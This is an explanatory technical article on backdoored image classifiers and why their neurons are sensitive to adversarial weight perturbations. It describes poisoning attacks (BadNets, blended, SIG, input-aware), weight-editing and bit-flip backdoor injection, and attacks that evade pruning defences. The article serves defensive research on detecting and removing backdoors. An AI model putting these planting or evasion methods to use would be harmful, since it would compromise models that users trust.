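# Sensitivity of backdoor neurons to adversarial weight perturbations

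## Backdoors, neurons and changes to a model's weights

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that stays hidden until the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary photographs about as well as a clean one, but when a picture contains the trigger, it returns a class the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. Wu and Wang (2021) reported in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* that small weight changes chosen to do as much harm as possible make backdoored models fail sooner than clean ones, and that the backdoored models then tend to misclassify inputs as the target class even without the trigger.

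Backdoors became a practical concern because training is expensive, so many users send the work to a cloud provider or download a model that somebody else has trained. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor in such a model. They trained detectors for US traffic signs that misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the image contained a trigger, a patch about the size of a Post-it note. On unaltered signs, the detectors' average accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that of a model without the backdoor. A buyer who tests such a model on their own photographs will not notice the backdoor, because none of the photographs contains the trigger.

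### Poisoned training data

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Wu and Wang did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. In their version of the BadNets attack, they put a 3×3 black-and-white checkerboard in the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images from nine of the classes and changed the labels of those images to "plane", the tenth. Each class has 5,000 training images, so this moved 250 images out of each of the nine classes, leaving them with 4,750 each and "plane" with 7,250. They then trained the network as usual.

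Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. The poisoned images show cats, ships and trucks, but they are all labeled "plane", and the only feature they share is the checkerboard. The easiest way to lower the loss on them is therefore to treat the checkerboard as strong evidence for "plane". Lowering the loss on the rest of the data still requires classifying images correctly, so the model learns to do that as well.

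Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on test images without a trigger (papers abbreviate it ACC or BA), and here it was 93.73%. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | y ≠ target ],

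where x is a test image, y its true class, T the operation that adds the trigger and f the model's prediction. In the example the ASR was 99.97%. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images that do not show planes, so the checkerboard failed on about three of them. The condition y ≠ target matters because a clean model labels real planes "plane" anyway, and counting them would give it an ASR of around 10%. Not every paper applies the condition, which makes low values hard to compare across papers.

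### Families of attack

Attacks differ in what the trigger looks like and in how much of the training process the attacker controls. Five families recur in the research on weight perturbations:

- Fixed patch: the attacker stamps the same small pattern on every poisoned image, as with the checkerboard.
- Blended image: the attacker mixes a second picture k faintly into the whole of the image x, giving αk + (1−α)x. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced this with a Hello Kitty cartoon and with random noise.
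- Input-dependent trigger: a second network generates a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image has little effect on another. The attack comes from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*.
- Clean-label poisoning: the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves every label as it was.
- Control of training or of the weights: the attacker alters the training procedure itself, or edits the finished model.

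The families overlap. Nguyen and Tran, for instance, train the trigger generator and the classifier together, so their attacker needs full control of training. By contrast, Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data, and reached an ASR above 90% with around 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition training set of about 600,000.

Clean-label poisoning exists because wrong labels are conspicuous. The 2026 paper *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* still gives this as the weakness of "dirty-label" attacks, which relabel the poisoned images. To test how conspicuous the labels are, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 by loss. The set contained 100 poisoned images, and about 20 of them were among the 300 with the highest loss.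 Leaving the labels correct creates a different problem for the attacker. A model can recognise a correctly labelled plane from its wings, so it has little need to rely on the trigger patch. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, only one choice of target class gave an ASR above 50%. Turner and colleagues solved this by slightly distorting the poisoned images before adding the trigger, which made the real object hard to recognise and the trigger the easier cue.

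Wu and Wang trained CIFAR-10 models with attacks from the first four families, including a second clean-label attack, SIG, whose trigger is a faint wave pattern across the image. With "plane" as the single target class, the attacks looked much alike on the usual tests, with an ASR of 94.26% to 100% and clean accuracy of 93.64% to 94.82%.

### Neurons, channels and batch normalisation

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer, forms a weighted sum, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function:

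output = σ(w·h + b).

Here h is the list of outputs from the previous layer, w is the neuron's weights, b is its bias, and σ is the non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

Most of the models in this research are convolutional networks, the standard design for images when the work began. In such a network, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The resulting grid of outputs is called a channel. Since a whole channel shares one filter, it is natural to treat it as a single neuron, and from here on "neuron" means a channel. This also keeps the number of neurons manageable. ResNet-18, the 18-layer network that Wu and Wang used, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons.

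Some neurons matter much more to a backdoor than others. In one of their traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer whose average output rose only when the trigger was in the image. They multiplied the weights feeding these neurons by a constant, then retrained the model's final layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Without the multiplication, the Swedish model classified 61.6% of triggered signs and 74.9% of clean signs correctly. Multiplying by 20 lowered these figures to 45.1% and 68.3%, so the change strengthened the backdoor considerably and reduced accuracy on clean signs by less. However, the factor was very large, and the researchers already knew which neurons to scale.

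A neuron perturbation works on the same principle but with factors close to 1. It turns the neuron's output into

σ((1+δ) w·h + (1+ξ) b),

where δ and ξ are the relative changes to the weights and to the bias. Both must lie between −ε and ε, and ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 0.1, every factor falls between 0.9 and 1.1.

Batch normalisation complicates this scheme. Many networks insert a step between the weighted sum z and the function σ that subtracts the channel's mean μ over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation s, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

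γ (z − μ)/s + β.

Batch normalization is meant to keep each layer's outputs in a stable range during training. It subtracts the mean μ from a neuron's output z and divides by the standard deviation s. Multiplying both the weights w and the bias b by 1.1 scales z, μ and s by the same factor, so the normalized result doesn't change. In networks with batch normalization, Wu and Wang therefore apply the factors 1+δ and 1+ξ to γ and β, the scale and shift that follow normalization.

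### Searching for the worst change

Most research on attacks against neural networks has concerned changes to the input. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model misclassifies it. The alteration affects only that picture and leaves the model unchanged. A change to the model's weights may shift its response to all pictures at once, without any change to the pictures themselves.

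The same search method, projected gradient descent, serves both purposes. It starts at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step that way. If the step takes any value outside the budget, the method moves that value back to the edge. Then it repeats. (It is called "descent" because training uses gradients to lower the loss; here the steps raise it.) Turner and colleagues applied the method to pixels to distort their poisoned images. For neuron perturbations, the method searches over the values of δ and ξ for all neurons together and computes the loss on a set of clean images with their correct labels. The result approximates the worst case, because the search can stop where small steps no longer help even though a worse perturbation exists elsewhere.

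The word "adversarial" refers to this deliberate search, and random changes of the same size are far milder. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th factor. For a small budget, the loss changes by roughly Σδᵢgᵢ. If each δᵢ is +ε or −ε at random, the terms largely cancel and the typical change is ε√(Σgᵢ²). If an adversary picks every sign to raise the loss, the terms add up to ε·Σ|gᵢ|. With n equal slopes, the adversarial change is √n times the random one, a factor of about 69 for 4,810 neurons. Real slopes are unequal, which makes the ratio smaller. The gap still explains why a network may tolerate considerable accidental noise in its weights, such as rounding errors from storing it at lower precision, but fail under an adversarial change within the same limits.

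Sensitivity, in what follows, means the rise in the loss on clean inputs under an adversarial neuron perturbation of a given budget.

### Three uses of adversarial weight changes

Researchers have used adversarial weight changes for three quite different purposes, which are easy to confuse because they are described in similar terms. Fu, Kiourti and Li (2022) note in *Dormant Neural Trojans* that the technique was first introduced to make networks more robust. During training, the optimiser shifts the weights in a harmful direction and then computes its update from the shifted weights, which favours solutions where small weight changes do little damage. The technique is therefore related to sharpness, the rate at which the loss rises as the weights move away from the trained solution.

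Attackers can also plant a backdoor in a clean model by changing its weights. Garg, Kumar and Goel (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, take a finished model and train it further to predict the target class on triggered inputs and to match the original model's predictions on all other inputs. After each step, they move any weight that is too far from its original value back towards that value. On CIFAR-10 the trigger was a 5×5 patch of zeros and the target class was "dog".

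| Network (clean accuracy before) | Largest change to any weight | Clean accuracy after | Triggered images labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (91.48%) | 0.002 | 86.82% | 18.11% |
| | 0.005 | 87.27% | 90.62% |
| | 0.01 | 89.76% | 99.78% |
| ResNet-56 (93.27%) | 0.002 | 89.34% | 75.39% |
| | 0.005 | 91.95% | 99.92% |
| | 0.01 | 92.23% | 99.99% |

Very small changes are enough, and at the tightest limit the deeper network is easier to attack. However, the attack lowered ResNet-20's clean accuracy by about four points at a limit of 0.005, which a careful user might notice. It also requires the original training data. Garg and colleagues obtained similar results on text classifiers, where a limit of 0.01 gave success rates between 92% and 100%. These figures differ from those on neuron perturbations in two ways. The limit is an absolute change to each weight, whereas ε above is a relative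 change to a whole neuron. The last column also includes pictures that really show dogs, so chance level is 10%.

Others have planted backdoors with even fewer changes. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes an attack that flips individual bits of the weights stored in memory. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, it needed 84 flips among 88 million bits. The survey also covers later work that refines the approach of Garg and colleagues so that the altered model agrees more closely with the original on clean inputs.

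The remaining use of weight changes is to reveal a backdoor already in the model, and the 2021 finding concerns this use. The person changing the weights is typically a defender who received the model from someone else and has a small set of clean images, but doesn't know the trigger or the target class. The search only raises the loss on clean images and has no term that rewards a particular class, so if the errors still concentrate on one class, the cause must be in the model or its training data.

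## The experiment that revealed the sensitivity

Wu and Wang compared three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was clean, one had the BadNets backdoor, whose trigger is a checkerboard in the corner of the image, and one had the input-aware backdoor, which gives every image its own trigger. Both backdoors targeted the class "plane". Wu and Wang searched for small changes to each network's neurons that would make it misclassify photographs without a trigger, and recorded how often each network failed and which classes it predicted.

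### The search problem

The search works on the relative changes δ and ξ defined above, one pair for each neuron. If w now stands for all the weights in the network and b for all the biases, the perturbed network's prediction for an image x is

f(x; (1+δ)⊙w, (1+ξ)⊙b).

The symbol ⊙ means that each neuron's own factor multiplies its weights or its bias. An adversarial neuron perturbation is the choice of δ and ξ that solves

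max L((1+δ)⊙w, (1+ξ)⊙b), with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε,

where L is the average loss on the clean images. With two numbers for each of ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons, the search adjusts 9,620 numbers in all. It has much less freedom than the attack of Garg and colleagues, which moved every weight separately. As long as ε is below 1, no weight can change its sign either, and a weight of zero stays at zero.

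ResNet-18 applies batch normalisation after each convolution, which cancels a common factor on a neuron's weights and bias. It cancels unequal factors as well. Let m be the mean of w·h over the batch and s its standard deviation. The perturbed sum is (1+δ)w·h + (1+ξ)b, its mean is (1+δ)m + (1+ξ)b, and its standard deviation is (1+δ)s. Normalising it gives

[(1+δ)w·h + (1+ξ)b − (1+δ)m − (1+ξ)b] / [(1+δ)s] = (w·h − m)/s.

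The search would therefore have nothing to work with. Once Wu and Wang move the factors to the scale γ and the shift β, the channel's output for a normalised value ẑ is

σ((1+δ)γẑ + (1+ξ)β).

δ changes how strongly the channel reacts to the image, and ξ changes its constant level. Even a small budget can change the output a lot. Suppose γ = 1, β = −0.9 and ẑ = 1, so that the output is 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the first term can range from 0.9 to 1.1 and the second from −0.99 to −0.81, which allows outputs from 0 to 0.29. A 10% change in the parameters can reduce the channel's output to zero or nearly triple it. If β were +0.9 instead, the output would start at 1.9, and the same budget could only move it between 1.71 and 2.09.

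Wu and Wang solved the maximisation with projected gradient descent, starting from a random point and taking 300 steps of size 0.001. In the usual form of the method, each step moves every number by the full step size in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ ← clip(δ + 0.001 · sign(∂L/∂δ), −ε, ε),

and likewise for ξ, where "clip" keeps the value within the budget. On this reading, a number can travel at most 0.3 in total, which is also the largest budget they tested. Up to ε = 0.15 that is enough to cross the whole interval from one edge to the other. At ε = 0.30, a number that starts below zero can no longer reach the upper edge, so the search may miss the worst perturbation. The error rates at large budgets are then probably too low. The same limit applied to every network, however, so it is an unlikely explanation for a difference between them.

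### How the three networks failed

All three networks made more errors as the perturbation budget grew. At any given budget, both backdoored networks misclassified more clean images than the clean network did. Without any perturbation, the three networks had performed similarly, and the two backdoored ones misclassified only about 6% of clean images.

Wu and Wang note that adversarial neuron perturbations also harm the clean network, although much less than the backdoored ones, and that more neurons become sensitive when the perturbation budget is large. Because the difference is one of degree, someone who perturbs an unknown model and sees it fail learns little about whether it is backdoored unless they know how badly a clean model of the same kind would fail at that budget.

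The search maximises the loss, but these results are error rates, and one can rise without the other. The usual loss for an image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This loss keeps growing as p falls, even after the image is misclassified. An image with p of one in ten billion contributes a loss of about 23, as much as 33 images with p = 1/2. The search can therefore raise the average loss by making existing errors more confident, without adding new ones. A higher error rate is still good evidence that the network is sensitive.

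Wu and Wang also recorded which classes the perturbed networks predicted. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, so an accurate network predicts each class about 10% of the time. As the budget grew, the clean network's predictions shifted towards a class unrelated to any attack, such as class 3 ("cat"). In both backdoored networks, most misclassified images went to "plane", compared with about one in ten if errors were spread evenly over the classes.

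The statement about misclassified images is more informative than the published curves, which show the share of all predictions. That share depends on how often a network fails as well as on where its errors go. For example, two networks could favour "plane" equally, both sending 60% of their errors there and still recognising all real planes. If one misclassifies 10% of images and the other 40%, "plane" makes up 16% of the first network's predictions and 34% of the second's.

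One plausible reason that a clean network favours a class is that a single perturbation has to work on all images at once. Strengthening the evidence for one class may be an efficient way to raise the average loss, and some classes will be easier to strengthen than others. Because clean networks also favour a class, errors concentrated in one class are not by themselves a sign of a backdoor. The backdoored networks stood out because the class they favoured was the attacker's target, and a defender who doesn't know the target cannot check that directly.

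Wu and Wang attribute the effect to neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images but become active when the weights are perturbed. However, one has to rule out a simpler cause in the training data before accepting any explanation based on the backdoor.

### The class-imbalance control

The relabelling in BadNets leaves 7,250 images labelled "plane" and 4,750 in each other class. A network trained on this data learns that planes are common, and this alone could bias its errors towards "plane".

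Bayes' rule shows how. For an image x, the odds of "plane" against "cat" are

P(plane | x) / P(cat | x) = [p(x | plane) / p(x | cat)] × [P(plane) / P(cat)].

The first factor on the right is the evidence in the image and the second is the ratio of the class frequencies, here 7,250/4,750, or about 1.53. When a photograph clearly shows a cat, the evidence overwhelms this ratio. If a perturbation garbles the evidence, the frequencies count for more, and the network may fall back on the most common label. (A network that treats checkerboard images as a separate case would have a ratio of only 5,000/4,750, or about 1.05, for everything else. But a perturbed network may no longer keep the two cases apart.)

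To test this, Wu and Wang trained another clean network on data with the same imbalance. They replaced the mislabelled images with more pictures of planes from an open-source labelled collection, which by the counts above means 2,250 new pictures. They used the same training settings as for the BadNets network.

They also examined a backdoor that creates no class imbalance. The SIG attack adds a faint wave pattern to 4,000 of the 5,000 plane images (80%) but changes no labels, so every class keeps its 5,000 images.

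| Network | Images labelled "plane" / in each other class | Error rate under perturbation | Where the errors went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, balanced data | 5,000 / 5,000 | Lowest, together with the unbalanced clean network | Towards a class other than "plane" |
| Clean, unbalanced data | 7,250 / 4,750 | Almost the same as the balanced clean network | Far fewer images labelled "plane" than with BadNets |
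| BadNets | 7,250 / 4,750 | Higher than both clean networks at every budget | Mostly "plane" |
| SIG | 5,000 / 5,000 | Higher than both clean networks at every budget | Mostly "plane" |

The clean network with 7,250 planes did not fail as easily as the BadNets network, and the SIG network did not behave like an ordinary clean one. Both results should have been the opposite if the imbalance were responsible. Wu and Wang conclude that the sensitivity comes from the backdoor itself, and the control supports this well for the error rate.

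The control is slightly less decisive about the direction of the errors. The BadNets network labelled many more images "plane" than the unbalanced clean network did, so the imbalance can't explain the whole effect, though it could explain a small part. The SIG network is better evidence here because its training data had no more "plane" images than images of any other class.

The effect also appears with the SIG data, where all the labels are correct, so wrong labels are not necessary to produce it. The comparison with the unbalanced clean network could not show this, because replacing the poisoned images with real planes removed 2,250 wrong labels along with the checkerboard. Learning from cats and trucks labelled "plane" might have made the network fragile, whatever pattern the images carried.

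In both the BadNets and SIG data, many training images contain a strange pattern, which always goes with the label "plane". The experiment did not include a network trained on images where the same pattern occurs equally often in all ten classes. This would have been a useful comparison, because such a network would have seen the pattern without learning to connect it with any class. If that network were as robust as a clean one, the cause of the sensitivity would have to be the link between pattern and class rather than the presence of unusual images.

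### How much the experiment covered

The evidence for the original finding is narrow. It consists of curves for three backdoor attacks and two kinds of clean network, all with the same architecture and the same dataset of tiny photographs. Wu and Wang averaged the class proportions over five random runs, so a single lucky search is unlikely to have produced the curves, but these runs don't show whether the finding holds for other architectures or larger images. They also trained backdoored networks with other attacks and architectures to test their pruning method, but published no perturbation curves for them.

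The target class was "plane" every time. The clean networks show that CIFAR-10 models do not all drift towards "plane" regardless of training. A stronger test would train the same attack with several target classes and check whether the errors follow the target. If the errors moved to "ship" when the target was "ship", it would be very hard to attribute them to something peculiar to pictures of planes, such as large areas of plain sky.

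Wu and Wang gave the unbalanced clean network the same training settings as the BadNets network, which is the right design for testing whether the backdoor causes the fragility. But a downloaded model of unknown origin may have been trained for longer, or with a different learning rate or amount of data augmentation, and any of these could affect how well it tolerates changes to its neurons. The experiment did not measure how much clean models differ for such reasons. If they differ a lot, some clean models may fail sooner than some backdoored ones, even though adding a backdoor to any particular model makes it more fragile.

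### Failing sooner and failing towards the target class

The result contains two claims that need separate evidence, although the original paper presents it as a single observation. For a budget ε, let E(ε) be the share of clean images that the perturbed network misclassifies, and T(ε) the share of those errors that go to the target class.

- **Fails sooner:** E(ε) is higher for a backdoored network than for a comparable clean one.
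- **Fails towards the target class:** T(ε) is much higher for a backdoored network than it would be for a clean one.

A network can fail sooner under perturbation without favouring the target class. Its training may have left it fragile for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and its errors could then fall in any class. Conversely, a backdoored network might withstand perturbation as well as a clean one up to a certain budget, beyond which nearly all its errors fall in the target class. Someone who looked only at error rates would miss that backdoor.

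Some backdoors have no single target class. In an "all-to-all" attack, the trigger shifts every image to the next class in the list, so that class 0 becomes class 1 and so on, with class 9 becoming class 0. Wu and Wang trained an input-aware backdoor of this type, which succeeded on 92.88% of triggered images, but their perturbation curves cover only backdoors with one target. If perturbing an all-to-all network did reproduce the backdoor's behaviour on clean images, each class would lose some of its images to the next class and gain about as many from the previous one, so each class's overall share of the predictions would hardly change. Detecting the effect would require comparing the images' true classes with their predicted labels.

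Adversarial examples are made by altering each image instead of the network. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that backdoored networks assigned more than 40% of these images to the backdoor's target class, while a clean network spread its errors evenly over the wrong classes. The altered images also produced internal activity similar to that of images containing the trigger, which suggests that both activate the same neurons.

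*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that altered images fooled backdoored ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 very often, but the errors were spread across classes, and the target class was among those the networks chose least. This held for different types of trigger.

Neither study contradicts Wu and Wang, because both change each image separately, whereas Wu and Wang make one change to the network that has to work on all images. The disagreement does show that an adversarial search can easily make a backdoored network misclassify images into classes other than the target, so measuring a high error rate isn't enough without checking which classes the errors fall into. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later observed both effects in *BAN* when they perturbed the neurons of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their results varied considerably between repeated searches, and they suspect the random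 starting points were the cause.

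## Why backdoor neurons respond so strongly

Wu and Wang's experiment showed that a backdoor makes a network more sensitive, but not how. Researchers have pointed to three properties of backdoor neurons, the neurons whose removal weakens the backdoor much more than it lowers clean accuracy. These neurons may be almost inactive on clean images and easy to activate, they may have an unusually large effect once active, and there may be only a few of them. A backdoor can have all three properties at once, but each would explain a different part of the sensitivity.

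### Dormant neurons

Wu and Wang's explanation is that backdoor neurons are dormant, or nearly inactive, on clean images, and the perturbation switches them on. Whether a small perturbation can do this depends on the two terms inside the neuron, the weighted input a = w·h and the bias b. The neuron adds these terms and applies ReLU, the function σ that replaces negative values with zero. In their first case, a and b are both positive, and the search raises the output by enlarging both. A footnote adds that if either term is negative, shrinking its magnitude also raises the output.

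The case in the footnote, where the input term a and the bias b have opposite signs, matters more. If both terms are positive and the output is near zero, both must be tiny, and the perturbation can multiply their sum by at most 1 + ε. Suppose instead that a = 0.5 and b = −1. The sum is −0.5, so the neuron does not fire. With ε = 0.4, the perturbation can multiply a by 1.4 and b by 0.6, which raises the sum to 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the neuron fires. The perturbation can make this neuron fire only if ε exceeds (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or one third.

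In general, the largest sum within the budget is a + b + ε(|a| + |b|). The table applies this to four invented neurons.

| a | b | Sum before | Largest sum at ε = 0.4 | Budget needed to switch it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Already on, but stays weak |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | None below 1 |

The second and fourth neurons have pre-activations equally far below zero, but the perturbation can activate only the second. An inactive neuron is therefore easy to activate only if two opposing terms nearly cancel.

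Batch normalisation makes such cancellation fairly likely. In ResNet-18 the two terms are γẑ and β, and the normalised value ẑ averages about zero, so a channel with positive γ that rarely fires typically has a negative β. If γ = 1 and β = −2, for example, the channel fires only where ẑ is above 2. At ε = 0.4 the search can raise γ to 1.4 and β to −1.2, which lowers this threshold to about 0.86. If ẑ followed a standard normal distribution, the channel would then fire at about 20% of positions instead of 2.3%. Wu and Wang did not report how often this occurs in real backdoor neurons.

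A completely silent neuron is also hard for the search to find. While its ReLU outputs zero, a tiny change to its factors doesn't affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and the search doesn't change them. For the neuron with a = 0.5 and b = −1, only about one in 64 random starting points within ε = 0.4 already switches it on. The search has more ways to reach a neuron in a real network, because the neuron may fire on some images and changes to earlier layers alter its input. Still, the search probably works mostly through neurons that are quiet on clean images rather than neurons that never fire. This may be one reason the results in *BAN* varied between random starts.

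The evidence for dormancy is indirect. Gu and colleagues had found neurons in a traffic-sign model whose average output rose only when the trigger was present. Wu and Wang took the general claim from Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), who proposed fine-pruning, a repair method that removes the neurons least active on clean images and then retrains the network. If inactivity were a reliable mark of backdoor neurons, fine-pruning should remove most backdoors. But when Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, applied it to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed above 70% for seven of twelve attacks. This suggests that looking for inactive neurons is a poor way to find a backdoor, but it doesn't refute dormancy, since fine-pruning only removes neurons from the last convolutional layer and some backdoor neurons may be in earlier layers.

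### Strong effects once active

Switching a neuron on does little harm unless the later layers respond to it. Suppose the neuron above, which reached an output of 0.1, feeds directly into the network's score for "plane" with a weight of 2. It raises the score by 0.2, which multiplies the odds of "plane" against any other class by e^0.2, or about 1.2. With a weight of 30, it raises the score by 3 and multiplies the odds by about 20. A backdoor neuron plausibly resembles the second case, because it has to help override everything in the picture that points to a cat or a ship. This would also explain why the errors go to the target class, whose score the neuron raises.

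The size of the trigger gives another reason to expect amplification. The BadNets checkerboard covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixels and still changes the prediction almost every time. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, therefore looked for channels that react strongly to small changes in the image. Their measure builds on the Lipschitz constant of a function g, which is the smallest number L for which

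‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. It gives the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. Zheng and colleagues apply it to each channel separately, treating everything between the image and the channel's output as the function g.

The exact constant is hard to compute, so they use an upper bound. For channel k in layer l it is

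‖w_k‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ··· ‖W_{l−1}‖.

Here W₁ to W_{l−1} are the weight matrices of the earlier layers, and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any vector. The last ingredient, w_k, is the channel's own weights, with batch normalisation folded in. ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so it adds nothing to the product. The calculation needs only the weights and no images. And because all channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, ranking them against each other requires only their own weights. (For convolutions, Zheng and colleagues simplify further by rearranging each channel's filter into a small matrix and using the norm of that.)

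This upper bound can be far above the true value. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and divides the second by ten, and the next layer does the reverse, each layer has a norm of 2, so the bound is their product, 4. Yet together the layers shrink both coordinates to a fifth of their original size. The bound is therefore more useful for picking out unusual channels within a layer than for estimating how strongly any channel responds.

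To test whether it picks out the right channels, Zheng and colleagues compared it with a second measure, the trigger-activated change, or TAC. This is the average change in a channel's output when someone adds the trigger to the image:

TAC_k = average over images x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(T(x))‖,

where F_k(x) is the channel's grid of outputs and T the operation that adds the trigger. Only someone who knows the trigger can compute it, so it is a research tool and not a defence. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10, the two measures were strongly correlated. A few channels had extremely high TAC, and most of those also had abnormally high bounds. This evidence is a scatter plot for one attack, without a correlation coefficient.

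Zheng and colleagues found broader support by removing every channel whose bound was more than three standard deviations above its layer's average, which reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81%. But in Xu and Koffas's experiments, the same method left an ASR of 99.62% for Adap-blend, an attack that tries to make triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, applied it to the deeper ResNet-50. Average clean accuracy fell from 92.20% to 50.41%, so some high-bound channels were evidently essential for ordinary images. The repair method FT-SAM relies on a related observation that backdoor neurons tend to have large weights.

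The argument is also incomplete because the bound describes only the path from the image to the channel, while sensitivity to weight changes depends on the path from the channel to the prediction as well. Zheng and colleagues draw this distinction when they compare their method with Wu and Wang's.

Rescaling a neuron can increase its bound and its TAC without making the network more sensitive to changes in its weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its bound and TAC ten times larger but leaves the predictions exactly the same. The network's response to a perturbation of that neuron also stays the same, because a factor such as 1.1 changes the weights and bias by the same proportion at either scale. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, discourages such lopsided scaling, so the measures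 may still agree with sensitivity in practice. However, a high bound or TAC is only indirect evidence of sensitivity to weight changes.

Iwahana and colleagues provide evidence on the second half of the path. They worked with the outputs of the last layer before the classifier and looked for the shortest vector s_k that, when added to the outputs of every clean image, makes the network assign all of them to class k. If r_i is the output for image i and v_k the classifier's weights for class k, the condition is

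(v_k − v_j)·(r_i + s_k) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the vector for the target class was unusually short in all six attacks tested. Its length was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below the average over the ten classes. The largest possible deviation for one class out of ten is 3. The next shortest vector was never more than 0.55 standard deviations below the average, and in a clean network the shortest was 1.48 below. Clean images therefore need a smaller push to reach the target class than to reach any other.

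The vector also closely resembled the change that the real trigger produces in the same layer, which may be why a search on clean images can reproduce the backdoor's behaviour. Like Wu and Wang's perturbation, the vector is a single change that has to work on all images at once, and the smallest such change pushes them towards the target class. The comparison is imperfect because the vector can point in any direction, while a neuron perturbation can only rescale existing terms.

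### Concentration in a few neurons

The remaining explanation is that a backdoor depends on a small number of neurons. This would clearly make those neurons stand out, but it is less obvious why it should make the whole network more sensitive.

For a small budget ε, the earlier estimates put the change in loss at ε·Σ|gᵢ| for adversarial perturbations and ε√(Σgᵢ²) for random ones. Whether a network has ten factors with a slope of 1 or a thousand with a slope of 0.01, the adversarial perturbation raises the loss by about 10ε, but the typical effect of a random one is about 3.2ε in the first case and 0.32ε in the second. Concentrating the same total slope in fewer neurons thus makes a network more vulnerable to random noise but, to this approximation, doesn't change the worst case. It also makes each of those neurons account for more of the damage, which matters to anyone trying to find and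 remove them.

Xu and Koffas measured concentration by computing TAC for 512 neurons in the last stage of ResNet-18. The values were substantially higher in backdoored networks than in clean ones, and certain neurons stood out from the rest. The comparison with clean networks is useful because their activations also change when a checkerboard or faint pattern is added to an image.

They then tested whether the prominent neurons were responsible for the backdoor. For each of ten attacks, they zeroed the weights of every neuron with a TAC above a threshold, trying a range of thresholds. Every attack had a threshold at which clean accuracy stayed high and the ASR was low. This is better evidence than a difference in activity, because it shows the effect of removing the neurons. It is also a best case, since the test used the real trigger and the threshold could differ between attacks.

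Pruning worked less well when Iwahana and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimate of the trigger's effect instead of the true effect, and removed a fixed proportion of them without retraining. On CIFAR-10, this left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 46.02%. The backdoor with input-dependent triggers almost disappeared, with an ASR of 0.32%, but Lira, an attack with a learned and nearly invisible trigger, still succeeded on 87.60% of triggered images. Errors in the estimate or a badly chosen proportion could explain this, or some backdoors may be spread across more neurons than others.

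The number of neurons involved seems to depend on the network and the layer. In a four-layer network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, Wu and Wang reduced the ASR from 99.99% to 0.43% by removing two of the 48 convolutional neurons. Removing 150 of the 512 neurons in the fully connected layer only lowered the ASR to 4.42%, and it lowered clean accuracy by nearly seven percentage points. They suspect that a simple trigger mainly involves the early layers, where a couple of filters can detect it. In ResNet-18, they had to remove about 5% of all neurons, or roughly 240, to make the ASR low, although some of those may have been unrelated to the backdoor.

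Xu and Koffas designed an attack called Grond that spreads the backdoor over many neurons. Removing the neurons with high TAC from a model attacked this way also lowers its clean accuracy.

### Whether the trigger and the weight changes affect the same neurons

Wu and Wang argue that a perturbation can easily activate backdoor neurons, and conclude that sensitive neurons are strongly related to the backdoor. That conclusion also requires that few other neurons be sensitive. Suppose that 50 of ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons belong to the backdoor and all 50 are sensitive. If 4% of the other neurons were also sensitive, that would add about 190, and only about one in five sensitive neurons would belong to the backdoor.

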